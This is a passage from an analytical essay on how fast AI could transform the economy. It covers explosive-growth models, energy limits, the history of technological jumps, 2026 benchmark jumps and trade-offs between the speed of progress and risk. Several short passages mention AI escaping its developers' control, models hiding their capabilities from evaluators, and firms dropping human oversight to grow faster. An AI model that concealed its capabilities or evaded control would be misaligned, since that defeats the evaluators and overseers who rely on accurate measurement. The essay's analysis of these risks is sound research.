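Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, and in their full model workers do move between tasks. If automation continues as it has since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would have been at a steady growth rate. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite around 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. The equations stop being realistic well before then. So the best-known model of weak links also allows an explosion within a lifetime, but only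 once machines take over the last human tasks.

These dates depend on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimated that rate by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Their figures imply that, across private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

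The other main uncertainty is whether AI will automate tasks one at a time, as earlier machines did. Clancy notes that electricity, chemistry and computers each transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2% per person. Tamay Besiroglu replies in their debate that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production, and companies had to reorganise around them. An AI that could do most jobs might replace many tasks at once with much less reorganisation. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. Bayesian Investor makes the same criticism of Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than they assume, and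 growth to be at least 30% by then.

Epoch AI's GATE (2025) models AI's abilities, the resources they require and economic growth together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that larger AI systems remain worth building only while their returns cover their cost. If early systems earn little because of bottlenecks, investment could fall and later systems could arrive more slowly.

Some of the weak links that limit growth are safeguards. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work will be the last bottleneck. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% left to human oversight limits growth. With a σ of 0.3 and nobody changing jobs, the formula gives only about a sevenfold rise in output. Companies and countries that wanted to grow faster would therefore have a strong reason to stop checking. Explosive growth might be dangerous more because people had given up oversight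 to achieve it than because of its speed.

Weak links also limit harm less than they limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks, because damage to one essential link can do great harm. Someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory doesn't need AI to be good at nursing or plumbing.

### What forecasters expect

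The economist Daron Acemoglu gives one of the lowest estimates. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports that he expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn. Even the higher figure would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. Jones and Tonetti cite a response by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and found a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as large.

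Acemoglu's estimate may be reasonable for the AI that existed when he made it. O'Neill and colleagues note that low forecasts consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. Such forecasts are weak evidence about the effects of AI that can run a laboratory or a building site. Jones offers a more useful sceptical view, because he expects AI to keep improving rapidly. He still expects its effects on growth to be modest for at least a decade or two (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

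Forecasters who take full automation seriously still disagree widely:

- Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30% in 2021.
- Erdil and Besiroglu thought in 2023 that the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century was about even.
- Clancy gave 10 to 20% and Besiroglu 65%, on the assumption that AI able to do most human tasks exists. They required growth of at least ten times the average of the past century, for at least a decade.

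These numbers are personal judgements, and Davidson's and Besiroglu's cover different conditions. Davidson also cites a survey in which economic experts expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. They all thought there was at least a 90% chance that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention advanced AI. Expectations about AI have changed greatly since then. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026.

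Political opposition could delay growth without preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing it would be so large. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of key machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Controls on advanced chips might last longer, because the chips are harder to copy than a spinning machine.

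### A thousandfold rise in a day

The extreme overnight case is easier to test than these forecasts because it would need so much energy. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, so a thousandfold increase in output would take 18,000 terawatts if energy use rose in proportion. That is roughly a tenth of the 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere. Efficient solar panels over all the world's land would supply only about 6,000 terawatts, according to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*.

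Other sources of energy would create a different problem by warming the planet. If fusion reactors supplied 18,000 terawatts, nearly all of it would end up as heat, about 35 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is around nine times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

Even with enough sunlight, nobody could build the equipment in time. For output to double every 2.4 hours, the whole economy would need a payback time of about three and a half hours. Every mine, chip factory and power plant would have to produce its own replacement in that time.

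Binder designed a solar power system to reproduce as quickly as ordinary materials allow. Its panels are thin plastic films that last only a year, and robots unroll them across the ground and staple them down. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy to make another one, so it would grow by about 10% a day if all its energy went into copying itself. A version large enough to power the thousandfold economy would take as much energy to build as the world now uses in 28 years.

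Factories, transport and processing slow growth further. Refining copper by electrolysis takes about a week, and solar panels that robots install after sunset generate nothing until morning. When Binder included such delays, the shortest doubling time for energy production was between ten days and a month. Ten doublings would take at least 100 days and need far more copper than known and suspected deposits contain, so the economy would have to find substitutes or stop growing earlier.

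Living things can double faster than this. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours, close to the pace of the overnight case, so copying at that speed is physically possible. But algae can't generate electricity or build anything large. Binder couldn't rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production using nanotechnology that did all its work locally, but even that would be dozens of times too slow for the overnight case.

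Some dangerous technologies might not take this long to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but far less about how hard it would be to build particular things with it. It proposes choosing a technology, assuming a specific set of AI abilities and number of copies, then estimating the time and resources needed. Epoch found only one public example, Binder's work on energy.

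Such estimates can be useful even when the technology is decades away. In 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket there and that gunpowder could not. But as Epoch points out, a growth rate doesn't show whether an AI could make a biological weapon or a self-copying machine. A weapon that needed one small laboratory would be possible long before the economy had doubled.

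### Could output become less material?

Output can grow faster than energy use, because it measures what people pay for, and some of the most valuable things, such as software, need little energy or material. Even if the physical economy could grow by only 10% in a day, output could rise a thousandfold in that day, provided each unit of output used about 900 times less energy.

Efficiency gains of that kind normally take a very long time, more than three centuries at 2% a year. O'Neill and colleagues stress that economies have struggled to grow without using more energy and materials, partly because people respond to efficiency by consuming more. Efficiency could rise much faster in AI software, where improvements might let the same chips do a thousand times as much work. But people would still want food, houses and transport, and those bottlenecks would limit the value of the extra thinking.

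Measured output could also soar because of how statisticians add up different goods. Suppose AI-made films account for 1% of all spending, and AI then makes a thousand times as many, each at a thousandth of the price. At the old prices, total output has risen 11-fold. At the new prices, it has risen by 1%. US statisticians combine the two by taking their geometric mean, which gives about 3.3-fold. Measured output rises this much even though people have no more bread or steel than before and will never watch most of the films.

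Measured growth can also be too low. Epoch notes that an economy could become fully automated and grow explosively in every ordinary sense while its measured growth fell. Binder therefore counts physical output without converting it into money. This is the better choice for judging danger, because military power depends on how many drones a country can build rather than on their price.

### From decades to hours

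The estimates range from decades to hours, a factor of about 100,000. The last column of this table assumes a constant growth rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue, 2075 | 28 years | 280 years |
| World economy today | 23 years | 234 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case, 2040 | 5.7 years | 57 years |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | 26 years |
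| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 17 years |
| Binder and Forethought, first automated economy | about 1 year | about 10 years |
| Hanson, preferred model | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 3 to 5 months |
| Binder's fast-copying solar power | 10 days to a month | 3 to 10 months |
| Extreme overnight case | 2.4 hours | 1 day |

The first two rows differ partly because Jones and Tonetti model American income per person. The rows between 20 months and a month matter most for the risk. With full automation and no new technology, an economy that doubled every year would grow about 23 times as fast as today's, slightly below the 30 to 60 times at which a lead of six months to a year could become decisive if weapons improved at the same pace as output. A country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production, enough to win many wars but perhaps not to disarm a nuclear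 power. If new technology later cut the doubling time to a month, the same head start would mean 24 doublings, or almost 17 million times the production, but the leader would run out of land and copper long before reaching that level.

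## How often does progress jump, and has AI's?

Technological progress sometimes jumps, though models of economic growth mostly produce smooth curves because nothing in their equations could make output jump. The histories of ships, bridges and explosives give a rough idea of how often jumps happen, and AI now has enough of a record to compare with them.

### Looking for jumps

AI Impacts spent several years searching the history of technology for discontinuities, meaning sudden departures from an earlier trend. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It then looked for a way to measure each one, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and kept those for which it found data, which left 38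 trends in about 21 areas.

They measured how far each new record was ahead of the trend, in years of progress at the old pace. They assumed that trends were linear or exponential unless the data clearly followed another curve. After two jumps in a row, they accepted the faster pace as the new trend, so a third record had to beat that pace to count as a jump. In a noisy trend with one figure per century, a point can easily be a hundred years off the curve without meaning much, so they also judged whether each jump was a clear break from a well-established trend, and called it "robust" if it was.

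They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which only 20 were robust. Fourteen were both robust and larger than a century, and ten events produced them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
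| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
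| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some famous inventions are not among the jumps the researchers found. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before penicillin was in wide use. The printing press cut the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43, but the sparse data show no clear jump.

Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that 32% of the trends studied contained at least one large, robust jump. That is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, yet these jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The 14% figure, though also an upper limit, is more relevant to AI risk, because the chance that AI will pass a particular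 level of ability in one jump depends on how much of the total progress happens in jumps.

### Nuclear weapons, by weight and by price

Over about a thousand years, the best chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, doubling in power about every 500 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, counting the weight of the whole bomb. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings, or nearly 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and gives about 7,000 years. If progress had been linear instead, the bomb would have been some three million years early.

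Measured by price, the jump disappears. These are the costs of explosive energy equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more bomb of the Nagasaki type, 1946 | $16,800 |
| The first nine bombs, including most of the cost of developing them | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The comparison makes nuclear weapons look slightly too expensive, because the prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost of killing people, and estimates that nuclear weapons were about as expensive as firebombing during the war and ten times cheaper by 1950. By either measure, they became cheap over years or decades. But a city's defenders cared much more about power per kilogram than about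 cost, because one aircraft could now do what had taken hundreds.

AI Impacts thinks the main cause of this jump was that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, though people often attribute it to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that timing mattered too, because physicists discovered that nuclear bombs were possible only after such bombs were already worth building. The United States therefore spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) almost at once, and there were no decades of weak nuclear bombs for anyone to observe.

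### Progress in the wrong column

Other jumps on the list came from steady progress in a technology that did not yet count towards the record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But it couldn't fly nearly far enough, so aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossings. When one crossed in 1919, it went about four times as fast as the best liner.

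The missile of 1957 followed the same pattern, and Grace points out that people could have predicted the jump. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have worked out that the speed record would jump as soon as a rocket could fly that far.

A few jumps came more from ambition than from technology. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its holds, and no one built a larger ship for some forty years. By weight it was about 400 years early, but by length only about 40, according to the forecaster Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*. The advantage of the first transatlantic telegraph likewise depended on the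 length of the message. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was an enormous advance for short messages, but a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

As in these examples, jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Jumps were especially rare in measures of how well a product did its main job, perhaps because people were already working hard on that. AI Impacts found weak support for this explanation in the Atlantic records. Between 1841 and 1909, when shipping companies competed for the fastest crossing, they broke the record often and in small steps, with only one jump equal to at least ten years of progress.

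Jumps also often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Before the discovery of 1987, for example, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, people who have just seen a jump should expect more fast progress, and shouldn't assume they will have time to catch up.

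### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

AI Impacts had looked specifically for jumps, so it could not say how common they were in general. To estimate that, Sempere took 50 technologies for *A prior for technological discontinuities* from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, including the first aeroplanes and wartime radar, so by his count 24% of the technologies had a big jump.

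Sempere's 24% is lower than AI Impacts' 32%, but nobody had selected the technologies he studied for their jumps. It is also higher than AI Impacts' earlier description of the rate for all technologies as "extremely low" would suggest. Among technologies that jump at some point, he estimated about a 1% chance of a jump per year, compared with 0.2% in AI Impacts' trends.

Most of the gap between the yearly rates comes from when the counting starts. AI Impacts averaged over whole histories, some of which include thousands of years when very little happened. Sempere ignored everything before 1750, and his rate fell to about 0.1% when he included the earlier centuries. The modern rate is surely the better guide to AI.

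The two projects also used different standards of proof. Sempere judged whole technologies from a short reading, while AI Impacts measured individual trends and set aside those with poor data. For example, Sempere counted printing as a big jump, but AI Impacts did not. He guessed that only a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust one, which would lower his rate to 8%. Broad and narrow technologies had the same share of big jumps when he checked, although a researcher familiar with the AI Impacts project had suggested that broad fields such as robotics were bound to contain a jump somewhere.

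So perhaps one technology in ten, and at most one in four, has a big jump at some point in its history. The chance of a jump just as AI becomes dangerous must be smaller, unless there is a special reason to expect one then.

Sempere raised his own estimate for AI to about 30%, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, looked as if it might have been a jump. He admitted that he had no principled way to make the adjustment. One critic replied that GPT-3 was simply a bigger model that performed as expected for its size. The critic also calculated that a secret trillion-dollar project would have been 10,000 times as expensive as the largest training runs of the time, but less than four years ahead of the trend, because those runs were growing so fast.

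### Reasons to treat AI as an exception

Before modern language models, AI Impacts collected arguments that AI progress is especially likely to jump. In the best known, Yudkowsky compares AI progress with the evolution of humans from other apes. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for skill with technology.

Another version of the argument is about size. If a larger brain made so much difference, adding computing power to an AI might too. But developers would then have good reason to add it early. By the time they approached human-level AI, they would already be using as much as they could afford, and a cheap improvement would be available only if something else suddenly changed. Developers have in fact behaved this way, increasing the computing power of their largest training runs several-fold every year.

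The argument that AI is missing a key insight is harder to dismiss. Intelligence may depend on one fairly simple method, which evolution found quickly and researchers have yet to discover. Finding it could improve AI enormously in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused a jump. Basic science does occasionally produce one, as it did with the superconductor and the nuclear bomb. But researchers may already have found the essential method, in which case further progress depends on computing power and refinement. Progress in the past few years fits this possibility better, since the leading systems still build on the language models of 2020.

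Spare computing power could make a late insight more dangerous. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained a new system can immediately run a huge number of copies. The world might go from no human-level AI to millions of them within days. AI Impacts replies that the same chips would already have been running millions of copies of a slightly worse system, just as a new audio player replaces an old one on computers everywhere without transforming music. Spare chips would then only enlarge a jump that something else had caused. That holds as long as the previous system was only slightly worse, so the argument about spare chips depends on the argument that a missing insight could make the new system much better. A milder version of this effect may already have happened, if OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 partly because the company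 had two years of unused ideas to apply.

Some abilities are useless until they pass a threshold. A boat that can almost reach the next island is not much better than one that can't leave the harbour. AI Impacts argues that crossing such a threshold need not cause a jump in value for money. It imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the bullets' speed would jump, but the gun's price would rise too and value for money would hardly change. The early nuclear bombs fit this pattern well. However, the argument applies only to abilities that someone is paying for, and no customer is trying to buy an AI that is good at seizing power.

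AI may also have to be much better than people at some things before it can replace them. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough for every road, it might be far better than any driver at noticing bicycles, and cyclists' safety could jump when such cars became common. People can usually get part of the gain earlier by combining a machine's strengths with their own, as drivers already do with satellite navigation. But some strengths, such as a computer's speed, are of little use when a person has to approve each step.

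AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing but considered the question open. Together, the arguments make a jump in some particular ability quite plausible, but they give much less reason to expect a jump in AI's overall usefulness. That is also the kind of measure that has jumped least often in other technologies.

### The smooth record

Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts study contained a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that 2008, when they were four years ahead of the trend, stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made neural networks popular, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

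The broadest measure of recent systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the best score has risen from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI, which produces the index, calculated that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024.

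The previous record was 169, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set shortly before. Fable 5.2 beat it by five points, or about four months of progress at that rate. Extending the whole trend from its start, when the leading model scored 137, gives a fairer comparison. The trend line reaches about 167 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was about seven points, or half a year, ahead. Part of that lead may be noise, since Epoch AI's error range for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 158 to 169.

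A jump worth half a year of progress falls far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points at once. The total gain since GPT-4 is only 52 points, so AI could transform the world without ever meeting this standard.

Faster growth since April 2024 has raised the index much more than any single jump has. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 afterwards, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The extra 7 points a year have added about 18 points so far, more than three times the gap between the last two record holders. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both accelerations came at about the time companies began training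 models to reason at length.

### Abrupt tests

Individual tests look very different. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems. The best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Much of the rise happened within a few months. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

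Computer security has seen an even sharper change. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded against the institute's hardest network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack, but they don't explain the difference between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor.

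A single release can bring a jump in one ability and smaller gains in others. Fable 5.2 raised the index record by five points, but its score on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, rose from Fable 5.1's 27.6% to 64.9%. Its score on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, rose less, from 56.3% to 69.9%, and it came second to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In a simple average of fifty tests, the 37-point gain in robot control would add less than one point. Composite measures are smooth partly because jumps in different abilities happen at different times.

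### How a scale makes a jump or hides one

A percentage score exaggerates change in the middle of its range and understates it near both ends. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the score rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The odds that a model solves a given problem therefore rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, a roughly 770-fold increase, equivalent to doubling about every six weeks. If the odds had grown at a steady rate, the scores at intervals of three and a half months would have been 5, 22, 59, 89 and 98%. A graph of those percentages looks like a sudden breakthrough followed by a slowdown, even though the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line.

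The same scale can't register much further progress. A model a thousand times better than GPT-6 Astra could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher, so a real jump would be almost invisible. Very low scores can also hide progress, because models may improve for years on problems they still can't finish.

Long tasks create jumps in another way. Suppose a break-in takes 30 steps and a model has to get every one of them right:

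| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model that succeeds at 80% of steps will almost never complete the task, while one that succeeds at 99.9% almost always will, although it is only a quarter more reliable at each step. Real models can retry failed steps, which improves their chances, but a modest gain at each step can still make a large difference to whether they finish. Something like this probably happened on the institute's network. Models were getting better at each part of an attack, as aeroplanes were getting faster before 1919, but the test didn't register the improvement until a model could complete the whole attack.

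Analysts can also choose a scale that makes a trend look straight. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does this by taking the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one day to two. This is a sensible way to see whether the pace of doubling has changed. But a straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with each doubling adding more working time than all the earlier ones combined.

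### What to measure for danger

For most kinds of harm, a single ability matters more than the average across abilities. A company with a badly defended network is in danger once an AI can break into it, even if the AI is bad at controlling robots. A company watching only the Epoch index in 2026 would have seen it rise a few points, as usual, while the best models went from never beating the institute's hardest network to always beating it. The index is more useful for judging the overall pace of AI progress, and for dangers that need many abilities at once, such as taking control of a country and then running it.

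Even a perfectly smooth composite index would not show the score at which an AI could escape its developers' control. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people can often predict how high a steady line will be next year, but they want to know what will happen in the world when it gets there.

Tests that give credit for partial success can provide some of the missing warning. An evaluator who records how many steps of an attack each model completes, and how reliably, may notice models approaching the threshold, just as someone watching rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have predicted the missile. This works for abilities that evaluators have thought to divide into steps, but less well for new methods of attack. The record would also be unreliable if models hid what they can do.

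One critic of Sempere's study thought the debate about continuity was nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and archives almost any development looks continuous on some graph, including the Industrial Revolution and the spread of COVID-19. The critic proposed looking at each change from the position of the people it affected. European ships improved gradually over centuries, but the Aztecs had seen none of the earlier versions. Much AI research is now done on unreleased models, so progress that looks gradual inside a laboratory can reach everyone else as a jump.

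## Is a slower take-off safer?

A slower take-off leaves more time to notice and correct mistakes, but some dangers grow with every year it lasts. Whether slowing AI down makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how large those dangers are and whether people use the extra time well.

### Risk per year and risk per step

Nuclear war is a risk per year. As long as several countries have large arsenals, each year brings some chance of a war, even without new inventions. The same would be true of biological attacks if AI could help terrorists design viruses and nobody had good defences. Training a much more capable AI can be a risk per step, because the danger comes from the new system, which might escape its developers' control. Merely waiting longer before training it does not change that risk.

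Suppose a take-off consists of ten such steps, after which the world is safe. Each year carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and each step carries 0.4%. At one step a year, the years add about 1% and the steps about 4%, for a total of about 5%. At half that speed, the take-off lasts 20 years, so the years add about 2%, the steps still add about 4%, and the total rises to about 6%.

Slowing down makes things worse in this case because nobody uses the extra time. If developers spend it on safety, and doubling the time before a step halves its risk, the steps contribute only 2% at half speed and the total risk falls from 5% to 4%.

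| Time for each step | Total risk if extra time makes no step safer | Total risk if doubling the time halves the risk of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 38% |
| 6 months | 4% | 8% |
| 1 year | 5% | 5% |
| 2 years | 6% | 4% |
| 4 years | 8% | 5% |
| 10 years | 13% | 10% |

In the last column, slowing down helps until each step takes two years. Beyond that, the extra time adds more risk than preparation removes. The numbers are invented, and the safest pace would be faster if the risk per year were higher. At 0.4% a year, for example, it would be one step a year. But at one step a month, the whole take-off lasts only ten months and the time itself adds almost no risk, so slowing down is worthwhile even if preparation helps only slightly.

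### Growth and total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the same trade-off for technology in general. It begins with a world where the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level, so the total risk halves. Faster growth can therefore raise the yearly risk for a while and still make long-term survival more likely.

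Stopping forever is the worst choice in this model, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe if it never falls. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is 63%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924, when the yearly risk may have been much lower, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

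Growth makes survival possible only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it might, because rich people gain little from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they will pay more for safety. The yearly risk would rise at first and then fall, as pollution often does when a country gets richer. In their simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years' progress, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

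The answer changes if the danger comes from developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly risk as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years at risk, so the total risk stays the same. Going faster lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. In the ten-step example, ζ is 2 when preparation helps, because doubling the speed doubles both the number of steps in a year and the risk of each, which quadruples the yearly risk.

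Nobody has measured ζ for AI. If people need a year or two to respond to a new problem, ζ is probably above 1 when progress is so fast that they have only weeks. Good policy can weaken this effect, because faster progress gives governments a reason to take stricter precautions. But the model makes those precautions unusually cheap by assuming that one measure can cover many experiments at once, as testing sewage for new viruses does. Other precautions, such as protective equipment, have to be provided separately for each laboratory. For AI, a single monitoring system might cover many models, but researchers would still have to study how each new one behaves.

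The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes this as a case against slowing down and says that people escape risk by outrunning it. But it also quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth raises the risk from new experiments if danger rises more than in proportion to their number. So even if some growth is safer than none, faster growth is not always safer.

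The most doubtful assumption for AI is that safety measures speed up along with everything else. The slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) give an example in which safety measures don't speed up. The danger grows in proportion to technology, and safety measures divide it by the square of the time elapsed, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of time, the total risk stays finite and people may survive. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A fast take-off would probably be closer to this example, since courts and parliaments won't work a hundred times as fast when AI researchers do.

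A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes a related criticism that the researcher Carl Shulman made of an early draft. The draft treated safety policy as a choice the whole world made together, weighing consumption against danger. In reality, a company that takes a dangerous step keeps much of the profit while everyone shares the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

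### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In its simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, so at some point they should stop using AI.

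How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use AI at all for either value of γ.

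The same formula shows why it matters how risk depends on speed. The table below keeps γ at 2 and doubles AI-driven growth from 10% to 20% a year:

| Yearly risk at 20% growth | When to stop | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Still 1% | After 5.5 years, three times as rich | 5% |
| Doubles to 2% | After 2.3 years, 57% richer | 4% |
| Quadruples to 4% | Before starting | None |

In the middle row, the risk of each step stays the same, so doubling the speed gives people the same gain at the same total risk in half the time. In the bottom row, each step becomes twice as dangerous because people have less time to prepare, and the gamble is no longer worthwhile.

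Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or makes consumption infinite. With γ at 2, people should accept at most a 7% risk for infinite consumption, compared with 5% for growth of 10% a year. A thousandfold rise in output within a day would therefore justify hardly any more risk than much slower growth. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk at 10% growth would rise to 29%, because longer lives offset a risk of early death. But Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so people who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

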